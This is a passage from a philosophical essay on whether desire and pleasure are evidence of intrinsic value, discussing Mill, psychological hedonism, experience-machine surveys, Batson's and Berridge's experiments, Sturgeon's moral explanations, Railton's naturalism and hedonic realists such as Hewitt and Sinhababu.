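Even if desire is evidence of some sort of value, that value may not be intrinsic. Mill says that each person's happiness is a good "to that person", and Fyfe could agree, since he thinks all value is relative to somebody's desires. To show that the general happiness is also a good, Mill adds these goods together. He explained in a letter that since A's happiness is a good, B's a good and C's a good, the sum must be a good. Some critics object that a whole need not have the properties of its parts. Miller replies that it sometimes does, since a pallet of gold bars is heavy if each bar is. But this helps Mill only if happiness is simply good, as gold is simply heavy, rather than good to a particular person. If A's happiness is good only to A and B's only to B, there may be nobody to whom the sum is good.

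### Whether people want only happiness

Psychological hedonism is the view that everyone's ultimate aim is their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Mill treated it as "a question of fact and experience", which people should settle by observing themselves and others. He also called it "a physical and metaphysical impossibility" to desire something out of proportion to how pleasant we find the thought of it, which suggests he did not expect observation to contradict him.

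Mill knew that people seem to want things other than pleasure. A miser wants money for its own sake, and some people want to be virtuous even when it brings them nothing. Mill thought these things begin as means to pleasure, become associated with it, and end up as parts of the person's happiness. Moore asked whether Mill thought the coins were part of the miser's pleasant feelings. Miller suggests a kinder reading, on which the miser wants the pleasure of knowing that he has the money. This reading makes Mill consistent, but it relies on a claim about misers that could be false. Perhaps some of them would rather have the money and worry about it than lose it and happily believe they still had it.

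Moore thought that hedonists confuse a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure. When he wants a glass of port, the idea of drinking it may please him, and that pleasure may help to cause his desire. But he already has that pleasure, so it can't be what he wants. He wants the port, and perhaps also the pleasure of drinking it. Moore argued that if he wanted only pleasure, his desire might as easily lead him to wormwood. This last argument is weak, since a hedonist can say that he chooses port because he expects to enjoy it more.

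The distinction is more useful in cases where a person can get the thing or the pleasure but not both. Fyfe describes one in *Happiness vs. Desire Fulfillment* (2006), where he answers the philosopher Richard Carrier's claim that all our values derive from a desire for happiness. A mad scientist kidnaps a parent and child and offers the parent two options. In one, he will torture the child but send the parent convincing reports that the child is happy and well. In the other, he will give the child an education, a good job and a healthy life, but use faked screams and videos to convince the parent that the child is being tortured. Either way, he will erase the parent's memory of the choice.

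If parents wanted only their own happiness, they should choose the torture and the cheerful letters. Fyfe says the vast majority of parents report that they would choose the child's real welfare. He does not cite a survey, though one would very likely show the same result. His explanation is that a parent who wants her child to be healthy and happy will try to make that true, whether or not she will ever know she succeeded.

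A reader called Annie replied under the post that parents choose the child's welfare because it makes them happier *now* to know that the child will be well. This may be true, but the relief lasts for a moment and the anguish for years, so a parent trying to maximise her own happiness would still choose the letters. She would also feel no relief if she did not already care what happened to her child. Annie could say that people always choose whatever is most pleasant to think about at the time. But she would then have to say the same about a parent who chose the torture, and the theory would no longer predict which option anyone will take.

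Fyfe's other argument is less successful. He says that if everyone desired only happiness, two people with the same beliefs would always act alike, yet one plays baseball while another watches cooking programmes. A hedonist can answer that the two have different beliefs, because each has learned that a different activity makes her happy.

A scientist might face a choice like the parent's if somebody invented a pill that gave her a stronger version of the joy of making a great discovery. Many scientists would presumably refuse to give up their research for it. They enjoy discovering things, and may do it partly for the enjoyment, but they also want to have discovered something. Psychological hedonism requires that pleasure be the only thing people want from what they choose, not just something they expect from it.

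### Surveys about the experience machine

The pill is a small version of the experience machine, which Fyfe used against Heathwood. Robert Nozick introduced the machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He offered readers a lifetime of whatever experiences they liked and expected them to refuse. Philosophers have used this to argue that pleasant experience is not all that matters to us, and many have then concluded that it is not all that is good for us.

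Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to plug into an experience machine because they do not want to leave the life they have, whether or not it is real. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the choice by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine and could now unplug. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, only 3 chose to unplug. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half still chose to stay in the machine.

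We learn little from the prison result alone, because almost any theory predicts that people will avoid prison. The Monaco result is more interesting because those students turned down a life that was real and presumably more enjoyable. Basil Smith (2011) objected that De Brigard's samples were too small and that, for the students, unplugging would also mean losing everyone they knew.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave different versions of the story to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality. Weijers then tried to remove the likely distortions, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports the effect of each change. Removing irrelevant features of the story lowered the preference for reality by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger's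 choice instead of the student's own lowered it by another 12, and changing the story so that neither option was the stranger's existing life lowered it by 12 more. After these changes, about 44% preferred reality.

Weijers later gave a cleaned-up version of Nozick's story to 140 Americans online, and 42% said that accepting a place in the machine would be best for them. The figure rose to 68% among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Much of what people value about reality may therefore be the particular people in it.

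These results count against the claim that nearly everyone prefers reality to pleasant illusion, but they do not save psychological hedonism. If people wanted only pleasure, everyone who believed the machine would work should accept it, yet large minorities refuse even in the versions most favourable to it. Attributing these refusals to a bias towards the life people already have does not help the hedonist, because a person who keeps her own life when offered a more pleasant one must want something besides pleasure.

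A better defence is that people do not fully believe the story. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists suspected distortions of people's intuitions, including worries that the machine might not work as well as promised and reluctance to give up responsibility for loved ones. The worry about the machine would help a hedonist, because an unreliable machine might be unpleasant. The reluctance would help only if it turned out to be a fear of feeling guilty.

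Critics of the surveys also raise what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection, that philosophers may judge imaginary cases better than students do because they are practised at thinking about them. This might matter when we ask whether life in the machine would be good, but not when we ask what people want, since philosophers are not experts on what students want. Weijers's online surveys asked what would be best, so strictly speaking they measured opinions about value, not what anybody would do.

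### Helping other people

The social psychologist Daniel Batson tested whether people ever help others for the others' sake. His experiments have the advantage that the participants believed they were making a real choice. In one, published with colleagues in 1981, 44 women students each watched another student, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actor and the shocks were fake. She seemed to find them very hard to bear, and the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

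Batson had told half of the observers that they could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, and the other half that they had to watch all ten. He also led half of each group to think that Elaine's interests and values were much like their own, expecting this to make them feel more sympathy for her. If people help only to end their own distress at seeing someone suffer, most of those who can leave should leave.

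Among the observers who thought Elaine was unlike them, 18% offered to take her place when they could leave early, and 64% when they had to keep watching. Most of those who thought she was like them offered whether they could leave (91%) or not (82%). It looks as if the less sympathetic observers wanted to stop feeling bad, and the more sympathetic ones wanted Elaine to stop being hurt.

Each group had only eleven women, so the exact percentages mean little. A hedonist can also say that the sympathetic observers helped because they knew they would go on thinking about Elaine after they left. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need, and found that sympathetic people still helped. Others have suggested that people help to avoid guilt or to cheer themselves up. Hedonists can always propose another explanation,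 and each needs its own experiment. But a single case of help that no private reward explains would be enough to refute them.

### Wanting without liking

Mill believed that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two parts of the same phenomenon. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that, at least in animals, the two can occur separately. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and gape when they taste something bitter, so Berridge could estimate how much they liked a taste without offering them a choice. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. These rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they licked their lips as before when the researchers put sugar in their mouths.

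A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge showed the reverse, wanting without liking. Whenever a certain lever appeared, rats received a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it and sniffed and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again. They cannot have been remembering the salt water as pleasant, because they had only ever found it disgusting.

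Berridge puts this sort of "wanting" in quotation marks because it is the pull of a cue on an animal's attention and movement, not a considered wish. Mill was mainly talking about what people think of as desirable, so the behaviour of a rat with a lever does not refute him. But people feel such pulls too. Some addicts crave a drug that they no longer enjoy and wish they had never tried. If a craving can grow stronger without the drug seeming any better, then wanting something does not always involve seeing it as good, and premise 1 of Orsi's reconstruction needs other exceptions besides people on precipices.

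### What people want and what is worth wanting

Psychological hedonism is therefore very probably false, which is a problem for Mill by his own standard. If desire is evidence that a thing is desirable, then parents' desire for their children's real welfare is evidence that this welfare is desirable, even when the parents get no happiness from it. Mill could still claim that happiness is good, but not that it is the only good.

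If desire is not evidence of value, then what Batson's students and Berridge's rats did is not evidence about whether happiness, or anything else, has intrinsic value. A hedonist can accept that people want many things besides pleasure and still think only pleasure is worth having, just as a doctor can think health is best for a patient who wants to go on drinking. The hedonist may even approve of the parent who chooses the child's welfare, because the child's happiness counts too. Similarly, if everyone had plugged into the experience machine, that would not have refuted someone who thought they were all wasting their lives.

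Believers in God have their own argument from desire. In *Mere Christianity* (1952), C. S. Lewis observed that babies feel hunger and food exists, and that ducklings want to swim and water exists. He thought that if he had a desire nothing in this world could satisfy, the most probable explanation was that he was made for another world. An atheist can answer that hunger is a sign of food because animals evolved to need and seek food, and that we have no similar reason to connect a longing for heaven with heaven. But evolution would have made animals hungry whether or not eating or staying alive was good in itself, so an atheist who gives this answer can't consistently treat people's desires as a sign of intrinsic value without further argument.

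## Whether facts about value explain anything people do

Some moral realists agree that we should believe in value only if it helps to explain what we observe, and argue that it does. Nicholas Sturgeon gave the best-known version of this reply in his 1980s paper "Moral Explanations". Harman had asked whether we need moral facts to explain our moral judgments. Sturgeon pointed out that we would have equally good reason to believe in moral facts if they helped to explain other things. If the injustice of a regime helped to explain a rebellion, that would be a reason to believe in injustice, whatever explained our opinions about it.

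### Sturgeon's test

Suppose a man in a green hat slips on some ice. He would have slipped whatever the colour of his hat, so the colour is irrelevant to his fall, but he would not have slipped without the ice. Sturgeon tests moral facts in the same way. He assumes for the sake of argument that moral facts exist, then asks whether other things would still have happened if those facts had been different.

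MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* applies the test to three of his examples. One is the claim that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. To imagine Hitler without the depravity, we have to imagine him without the racism, paranoia and self-importance that led to his orders. Without those traits, he would not have given the orders, and we would probably not think him depraved. So his depravity is not irrelevant in the way the colour of the hat is.

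Another example is the growth of opposition to slavery. Although slavery was ancient and existed throughout the New World, vigorous and widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and English- and French-speaking North America. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than the earlier slavery in Latin America. If it had been less bad, enslaved people would have suffered less, and the opposition would probably have grown more slowly. This may be poor history, since it does not obviously explain why the movement was so strong in Britain, where few people had seen a plantation. But Sturgeon could welcome that objection, because it treats his appeal to the badness of slavery as an ordinary historical hypothesis.

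The last example is Harman's case of children burning a cat. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and we would not have condemned them. Whether this is true depends on who is watching. Someone who hates children, and assumes they are misbehaving whenever they enjoy themselves, would condemn the stroking too. The wrongness of burning the cat would then not explain her judgment.

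All three examples pass because of supervenience, which means that we cannot remove the wrongness of the burning without changing anything else. We also have to remove the petrol or the cat's pain, and Harman agrees that these affect what we think.

Harman may have meant a different test, which keeps the petrol, the flames and the pain and removes only the wrongness. Sturgeon accepts that we would then judge the children exactly as before. But he argues that protons fail this test too. If the physicist's theory were badly wrong, and trails in a cloud chamber had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still see a trail and think a proton had made it. Sturgeon concludes that moral facts and protons both pass or both fail, depending on which test we use.

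The two cases are still not quite alike. If no proton made the trail, something else did, and the physicist still has to find out what. If burning the cat was not wrong, we have nothing new to explain, because the scene and our dislike of cruelty still account for our judgment that it was. Sturgeon objects that this contrast will convince only people who already doubt that our moral views are roughly true. But even someone who is certain that the burning was wrong can see that its wrongness isn't needed to explain why she thinks so.

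### What the test lets through

Suppose lightning burns down a barn. If there had been no thunder, there would have been no lightning, and the barn would still be standing. Thunder therefore passes Sturgeon's test, although it did not cause the fire. Value accompanies natural facts at least as reliably as thunder accompanies lightning, so it would pass the test whether or not it had any effects.

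A believer in God could use the test too. Suppose there is a God who is displeased by all cruelty. If what the children did to the cat had not displeased God, it would not have been cruel, and we would not have condemned it. God's displeasure therefore passes the test for the same reason wrongness does. No atheist would count this as evidence for God, so an atheist who counts Sturgeon's examples as evidence for value has to find a difference between the two cases.

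Sturgeon first used the test to answer Harman's claim that moral facts seemed completely irrelevant to our judgments, so he did not need it to prove that moral facts exist. But Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, quotes a later paper in which Sturgeon argues that injustice can provoke rebellions, as poverty can, and that it is hard to see how it could do so without being real. This argument requires injustice to cause rebellions, not just to accompany whatever causes them.

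### Explaining by guaranteeing a cause

"The conductor was annoyed because someone coughed" is a good explanation, although he was annoyed by one particular cough, from a man called Brian. The fact that someone coughed is more general than the fact that Brian did, and it guarantees that some particular person coughed. It is not a further event that accompanied Brian's cough, as thunder accompanies lightning. We also learn from the general explanation that the conductor would have been just as annoyed if Ben had coughed, which we don't learn from "Brian coughed".

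The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a programme explanation. It cites a property that does not itself produce the effect but ensures the presence of one that does. Sinclair (2012) gives fragility as another example in *Expressivist Explanations*. A glass is fragile because of its microscopic structure, and that structure makes it break when it falls. If we say that the glass broke because it was fragile, we imply that it had some structure that made it break, without saying which.

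David Brink's example of political protest in South Africa before 1990 seems to work in the same way. Racial oppression there consisted in particular legal, economic and social restrictions. Slightly different restrictions would also have been oppressive and caused protest. Brink therefore thinks that "oppression" explains the protest better than a list of the actual restrictions. He adds that the only thing all the possible sets of restrictions have in common is that they are oppressive.

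This last claim is doubtful. The restrictions would also all have impoverished and humiliated most of the population. That description is just as general, and it captures more directly what people were protesting about. Some injustices hurt only people who cannot protest, such as those not yet born, and we would not expect such injustices to cause unrest.

Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, raises a different problem, about the word "oppression" itself. Cline relies on Pekka Väyrynen's theory that words like "oppressive", "honest" and "lewd" only describe things, and that we hear praise or blame in them because we know what speakers usually think of such things. Suppose that Jim Morrison's lewd behaviour on stage in Miami in 1969 led to his arrest. His lewdness explains the arrest equally well whether lewdness is very bad or harmless. If Väyrynen is right, "honesty creates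 trust" can likewise be true whether or not honesty is good, so it does not show that goodness explains anything.

Väyrynen's theory is controversial, but we can avoid relying on it by looking at explanations that use words like "good", which clearly evaluate. Cline compares "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize" with "Mother Teresa's selfless charity won her a Nobel Prize". The second is a much better explanation, because there are many ways of being good and most of them don't win prizes. "She was good" would explain the prize only if any kind of goodness would have impressed the Nobel committee, just as "someone coughed" explains the conductor's annoyance because any cough would have caused it.

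Programme explanation also helps naturalists more than robust realists. A naturalist can say that the oppression consisted in the restrictions, as the glass's fragility consists in its structure. Wrongness is then not a further fact that accompanies cruelty, as God's displeasure would be. Robust realists think wrongness is a further fact, so they cannot distinguish it from God's displeasure in this way. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, still advises realists who reject naturalism to stay open to the idea that moral properties cause things.

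### Whether the best explanation mentions value

Brian Leiter thinks Harman and Sturgeon were arguing about the wrong question. In *Moral facts and best explanations* (2001), he points out that a fact can be relevant to an explanation without being part of the best explanation we have. Realists who infer that moral facts exist because they explain things need those facts to be part of the best explanation.

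Leiter thinks psychology usually explains what people do better than facts about value do. According to Cline, he holds that perceiving someone as honest explains people's trust in her better than her actual honesty does. He also thinks that calling Hitler depraved just restates what we wanted to explain. Someone who asks how a person could order the murder of millions already knows that doing so was depraved, and wants to hear about Hitler's beliefs, hatreds and ambitions.

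He is clearly right about some cases. A charming swindler wins people's trust, and an honest man with a shifty manner may not. But a shopkeeper's honesty may explain why her customers still think she is honest after twenty years, since by then they would have noticed if she often gave them the wrong change. Cline considers a similar reply about South Africa, that people probably thought there was racial oppression because there was.

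In other cases, nobody needs to perceive anything moral. In one of Sinclair's examples, a child thrives because his parents treat him decently. This explanation could be true even if neither he nor his parents ever thought of his upbringing as decent, so we can't explain his thriving by somebody's perception of decency instead.

We might explain why a child thrives by describing his upbringing in more detail, without calling it decent. Simon Blackburn, whom Sinclair quotes, says that an upbringing is decent because of other features, such as meeting the child's needs and responding when he tries to communicate, and that these features are what make him thrive. Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly thinks that when rudeness seems to cause something, the entire cause is the behaviour that makes a person rude. Alexander Miller argues that we need moral explanations only because we don't know all the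 underlying details.

Naturalists answer that this reasoning would rule out far too many explanations. Someone who knew how every particle in a person's body was moving could explain the person's behaviour without mentioning beliefs, desires or DNA, but we don't conclude that these explain nothing. Majors (2003) argues in *Moral explanation and the special sciences* that if naturalism about ethics is true, moral properties have effects provided that the properties studied in sciences like biology do. Fyfe should find this reply hard to reject, because his own argument depends on explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires.

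This is a good reply to Thomson and Miller, but a weaker one to Leiter. Biologists have a detailed theory of DNA, which they can use to predict who is likely to inherit a disease, but nobody has a comparable theory of wrongness. To answer Leiter, a naturalist has to find a kind of value that explains people's behavior well enough to be worth mentioning.

### Reducing value to natural facts

Naturalists can also avoid competing with psychology by saying that facts about value are made up of the facts that psychologists use. Sturgeon's example is Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to rescue the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada mountains, but spent his time arranging his own comforts. One explanation is that he failed because he was "no damned good". Harman would explain the failure by his vanity, his indecision and his indifference to the people he was meant to save. According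 to Pomona College's notes, Sturgeon replies that these traits are what made Woodworth no damned good. Sturgeon thinks we discover this, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, and that it isn't just a definition. He then has to explain how we discover it, which is much harder than in the case of water.

Sturgeon does not think we can translate moral facts fully into non-moral terms. Harman answers his own problem more ambitiously, by suggesting that value facts may be reducible to other facts, as facts about the average American are. In *Ethics and observation*, he begins with things that have functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, so a good heart pumps steadily, and a heart that falters is not doing what it ought to. Neither "good" nor "ought" refers to anything mysterious here. With some other things, what is good depends on which interests we have in mind. A heavy waterproof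 watch is better than an elegant one for deep-sea diving but worse for a party.

A traditional objection is that however we describe an act in natural terms, whether we ought to do it seems to remain an open question. A doctor who agrees that an operation would satisfy all the relevant interests can apparently still ask whether she ought to perform it. Harman replies that someone who knows no chemistry can agree that a glass contains water and still wonder whether it contains H2O, although water is H2O. The question about H2O is open to that person only because they don't know enough chemistry.

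This answers the objection but does not show that any particular reduction is correct. Another of Harman's examples is "A thief ought to wear gloves". This is true if it means that gloves help thieves avoid getting caught, but it gives nobody a reason to steal. Such a reduction makes "ought" easy to understand by tying it to aims that a person may not have.

### Railton's account of a person's good

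Railton (1986) works out a reduction in much more detail in *Moral Realism*. He starts with what is good for a particular person, which he calls non-moral goodness. To be real in his sense, this goodness must exist whether or not anyone thinks it does, and must be able to affect what we think and do.

Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't realise it. Milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse, while plenty of clear liquid would soon make him feel better. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who reasons perfectly and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and situation. If he were in Lonnie's place, Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear liquids.

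Railton says that Lonnie has an "objective interest" in drinking clear liquids. The interest consists in the facts that Lonnie-Plus would base his choice on, such as Lonnie's dehydration and the effects of milk. In general, where A is any person:

- X is good for A if and only if X would satisfy one of A's objective interests.
- X is *intrinsically* good for A if and only if X is in A's objective interest without reference to any other objective interest of A's.

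Lonnie-Plus's choice does not make clear liquids good for Lonnie. He chooses them because of facts that hold whether or not anyone knows them.

Railton uses this kind of goodness to explain why people fare differently. Another dehydrated traveller, Tad, wants clear liquids, drinks them and soon perks up, while Lonnie, who also got what he wanted, remains listless. Tad does better because his wants fit his interests better. Lonnie may be just as confident that his own wants fit his interests, so replacing the fact about value with a belief about value, as Harman did with the children and the cat, would leave the difference unexplained.

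A person's good can also explain how their desires change. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he sees a 7-Up sign in a shop window and buys some because the drink is familiar. By the next morning he feels much better. On later trips he looks for 7-Up or something like it when he is ill, and eventually he wants clear drinks and dislikes milk whenever he feels that way. He may never learn that he was dehydrated. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. Through trial and error, people tend to keep the wants that turn out well for them.

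Railton draws some rough predictions from this. He expects people usually to judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and to improve with experience. He also expects them to agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike, as with basic needs, and where trial and error works well. He does not claim to have tested these predictions, but they could turn out to be false, so they are a start on the kind of theory needed to answer Leiter's objection. Railton also denies that reducing a person's good to other facts would stop it from explaining anything. Chemists still explain how atoms combine by their valence (roughly, the number of bonds an atom can form), although physicists can explain valence by the structure of the atom.

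Railton's account is weakest where it links what is good for Lonnie to what he comes to want. Lonnie learns to want 7-Up because he feels better after drinking it, but a smoker can learn to want cigarettes because they relieve his bad moods. So perhaps relief explains both desires, and it just happened to coincide with Lonnie's good. Railton admits that our wants can differ greatly from our interests, but he replies that humans would not have lasted long unless meeting their essential needs was more likely to make them feel well than neglecting them. That is plausible for food and water, but less so for interests whose neglect takes decades to hurt us.

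### Why a sceptic can accept Railton's account

In a post on Atheist Ethicist (2016), Fyfe agrees that Lonnie's story is an example of value that meets both of Railton's conditions, and he notes that Lonnie comes to desire as an end what he first desired as a means. In a second post, he adds that water would make Lonnie feel better and milk would make him feel worse regardless of what Lonnie believes or wants. Fyfe can say all this without believing in intrinsic value, because the story contains only facts about drinks, bodies and desires.

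Railton would not be surprised, since he says that even "perfect moral skeptics" can accept this kind of goodness. It is goodness *for* someone, and it exists only because humans do. Even what he calls intrinsically good for a person depends on what a better-informed version of that person would want. Fyfe had trouble with the smoker who doesn't care what happens to him after fifty. Railton can say that the smoker has a reason to stop if a fully informed version of him would want him to care. But if that version would be just as indifferent, Railton can give him no more reason to stop than Fyfe can.

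As Fyfe quotes him, Railton also identifies what is morally right with what we would rationally approve of if we were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. But he does not think this gives everyone a reason to be moral. He describes a knave who understands justice perfectly well and takes account of it in his schemes because he knows it affects how other people behave. The knave can say, "Yes, my attitude is unjust," and then ask, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks the knave need not be mistaken. A robust realist would say he is, because he ought to care about justice whatever he wants, but Railton's explanations do not support that claim.

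People can also agree completely about what explains an event and still disagree about its value. In another of Sinclair's examples, Cain thinks that the immorality of Wall Street bankers, by which he means their greed, caused the financial crisis of 2008. Ayn also thinks that greed caused the crisis, but she considers greed a virtue, so she says that the bankers' virtue caused it. Even if greed did cause the crisis, we cannot tell from that which of them is right about greed.

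A naturalist who succeeds will therefore have found a natural property that helps to explain what people do. Fyfe can accept the property and call it something else, such as what a person would want if she knew more. Similarly, if someone told him that by "God" she meant only the love between people, he could agree that God greatly affects human behaviour and remain an atheist.

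## The experience of pleasure and pain as evidence

Some people who believe in intrinsic value think their belief can be justified even if intrinsic value explains nothing, because they have noticed it in their own experience. When a woman shuts her hand in a car door, the pain seems bad to her while she feels it. She does not infer that it is bad from how she behaves. If the pain's seeming bad is evidence, she has the same kind of grounds for believing in intrinsic value as Feldman and Conee's observer has for believing that there is something green in front of her.

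In *Hedonic Value*, Stuart Rachels tries to base ethics on experiences like this. He accepts that the modern scientific picture counts against intrinsic value, since it is hard to see why one arrangement of matter should be better than another. But he thinks a person in severe pain has stronger evidence that her pain is bad in some way. She can't share this evidence the way she could show a friend a newspaper report of a death. Rachels then argues by analogy that if severe pain is bad, milder pain is probably bad too, though less so, and pleasure is probably good.

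Korsgaard thinks that philosophers who make such claims are only expressing confidence. Rachels agrees that severe pain makes him confident, but he thinks the confidence is appropriate. To settle this, we need to explain how a feeling could be evidence about value.

### Goodness as a feeling

In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Sharon Hewitt (2008), who now writes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, holds that all pleasant experiences share a felt quality, that all unpleasant ones share the opposite quality, and that these qualities just are intrinsic goodness and badness. She later called this view analytic hedonism. It is hedonism because she holds that only pleasure is good in itself, and it is analytic because she holds that this is true by definition.

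People learn what red is like by seeing it, and nobody can convey it to someone born blind. Hewitt thinks we get the concept of intrinsic goodness in the same way, by feeling pleasure. R. M. Hare thought that if all objective values disappeared from the world and people went on caring about the same things, it would make no difference. Hewitt replies that people are part of the world, so value could be part of what they feel, and a person in a hot bath would notice if its goodness disappeared.

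The badness of a toothache depends on minds, since nothing without a mind has toothache. But Hewitt thinks it does not depend on anyone's judgment. A hermit who has convinced himself that his toothache is a blessing still has a feeling with that bad quality. She therefore calls such facts objective and thinks we can observe them. We find the basic ones by attending to our own experience, then use ordinary research to find out what makes people feel better or worse. Despite her paper's title, she is a naturalist realist rather than a robust one like Enoch, because she thinks value is nothing beyond these felt qualities.

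Hewitt's main example is pain, which she divides into a sensation, such as that of being cut or burned, and a feeling of badness that normally comes with it. Patients on morphine often say that they can still feel the pain but no longer care about it, and so do some people who have had lobotomies. She infers that they still have the sensation but have lost the feeling of badness.

This lets her answer a dilemma from the philosopher Sharon Street. If a man comes to enjoy a sensation that most people find painful, it is hard to believe that the sensation is still bad. But if it isn't, its badness seems to have depended on people's attitudes all along. Hewitt replies that the bad part was always the other feeling, not the sensation, and that this feeling is bad whatever anyone thinks of it.

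Street would say that morphine only removes an inclination to avoid the sensation. Hewitt answers that people can avoid harm without feeling pain, and can feel pain without planning to avoid it. People with severed spinal cords may pull a leg away from something harmful in a way that looks deliberate, yet report no pain. Newborn babies can't plan to escape pain, but most of us believe they feel it.

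Paul Brand worked with leprosy patients who could not feel pain in their hands and feet. He made gloves and socks with sensors that warned them when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on regardless. Brand and his colleagues then tried a system that responded to danger by causing pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients turned it off.

These cases make it likely that feeling bad is more than moving away from something or planning to do so. But Fyfe could accept all of them, since he agrees that people have feelings and want some of them to stop. The cases don't show that those feelings are bad in any further sense.

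### The reliability of introspection

Neil Sinhababu reaches hedonism by asking which of our moral beliefs come from a source we can trust. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, argues as follows:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it generates are true.
2. Introspection, or looking inward to see what our experience is like, is reliable in generating the belief that pleasure is good.
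3. No other process is independently reliable in generating moral beliefs.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

If a process has generated 1,000 beliefs, 954 of them true, and we know nothing else about it, we should give each belief a probability of 0.954. The word "independently" in premise 3 excludes processes like trusting other people's moral opinions, which is reliable only if those opinions are mostly true.

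In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu supports premise 3 mainly by appealing to moral disagreement. One example comes from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. People have disagreed as deeply about slavery, genocide and the treatment of animals. When two people contradict each other about an objective matter, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. Whatever produces most of our moral beliefs must then be unreliable.

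Sinhababu thinks this argument doesn't undermine introspection, because introspection produces only a few moral beliefs and has a good record on other subjects. For example, someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, who is sceptical about much introspection, accepts that we can tell whether we are in serious pain. Sinhababu compares himself to Galileo, who had reason to trust what his telescope showed of Jupiter's moons because it was reliable for distant things on Earth. When Sinhababu occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again.

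The telescope comparison assumes that if introspection is reliable about other things, it is also reliable about goodness, which a sceptic would dispute. Moons reflect light as ships do, so an instrument that shows us ships should also show us moons. But even a thermometer with a perfect record doesn't measure whether a room *ought* to be warmer. Whether introspection can detect goodness depends on what goodness is. Sinhababu admits that even if goodness is pleasure, as water is H2O, someone could know that pleasure was present without being in a position to know that goodness was.

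Sinhababu tries to close this gap with a theory about feelings. A quotation is accurate if it has the same words as the original, and "vroom vroom" is accurate to the extent that it sounds like a car. He thinks that pleasant feelings such as hope are also accurate by resembling what they are about, so they are accurate about pleasure, and that the good is what everyone should hope for. But a weather forecast can be accurate about rain without resembling it, so he needs a reason to think that hope is more like a quotation than a forecast.

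The argument from disagreement does not help with this problem, because it depends on there being a moral truth for people to be wrong about, which Sinhababu says he is assuming. A realist might therefore use the argument to decide which values to keep, but a sceptic will still want a reason to accept premise 2.

### Feeling good and being good

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that arguments like these confuse the claim that pleasure feels good with the claim that it is good. He imagines a nihilist who agrees that pleasure feels good, and that nobody is wrong about how their own pleasure feels, but who doesn't accept the hedonist's conclusion that pleasure must therefore be good. She accepts "it feels good" as a description of an experience without thinking that anyone has a reason to bring about more experiences of that kind.

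This is a serious problem for robust realists, for whom goodness is a further property. Carlsmith points out that if eating bricks had this property and pleasure did not, pleasure would feel exactly the same, and we would be just as sure it was good. A robust realist could say that introspection detects the further property as well. But this is a much bolder claim than saying that we know what our own feelings are like, and it needs its own defence.

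Hewitt does not believe in a further property, so she does not have to justify inferring one from experience. Carlsmith objects that her argument rests entirely on her definition of goodness. In his example, Phoebe has signed a notarised statement that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Allan drugs her and puts her in one anyway so that she will have more pleasure. Wendell sees this and has a strong intuition that it is wrong, but he also thinks that the pleasure of his hot bath is good.

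If Hewitt is right, Wendell should keep his belief about the bath and give up his belief that what Allan did to Phoebe was wrong in itself. But Wendell feels only that the bath is pleasant. To conclude that it is good, he must already accept that "good" means having that sort of feeling, and he can't learn that from the experience itself.

Moore's open-question objection applies to this definition as it did to Harman's. Hewitt replies that the question of whether pleasure is good seems open partly because "good" can also mean good all things considered. A torturer's pleasure may be good in itself and still be very bad overall, because of what it leads him to do. She would find it incoherent to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. She may be right, but a nihilist says that pleasure is neither good nor bad, not that it is bad, and we seem to understand that claim.

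### Whether we notice only our own dislike

A sceptic who denies that pain is really bad should be able to explain why it seems bad. The usual explanation is that we dislike it or want it to stop. Korsgaard says that pain consists of sensations we are inclined to fight, and that lying down helps because we fight them less, even though the sensations stay the same. On this view, someone who concludes from introspection that her pain is bad has observed only her own attitude to it.

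Rachels argues that unpleasantness is part of the experience itself. He rejects the idea that unpleasant feelings are just the ones we are moved to end, and borrows a counterexample from Henry Sidgwick. Being tickled makes people struggle to get away, but it is usually only slightly painful, if at all. By contrast, severe embarrassment can make a person freeze, and someone who is depressed may feel terrible and have little impulse to do anything about it. Berridge's experiments on rats also suggest that wanting is different from liking.

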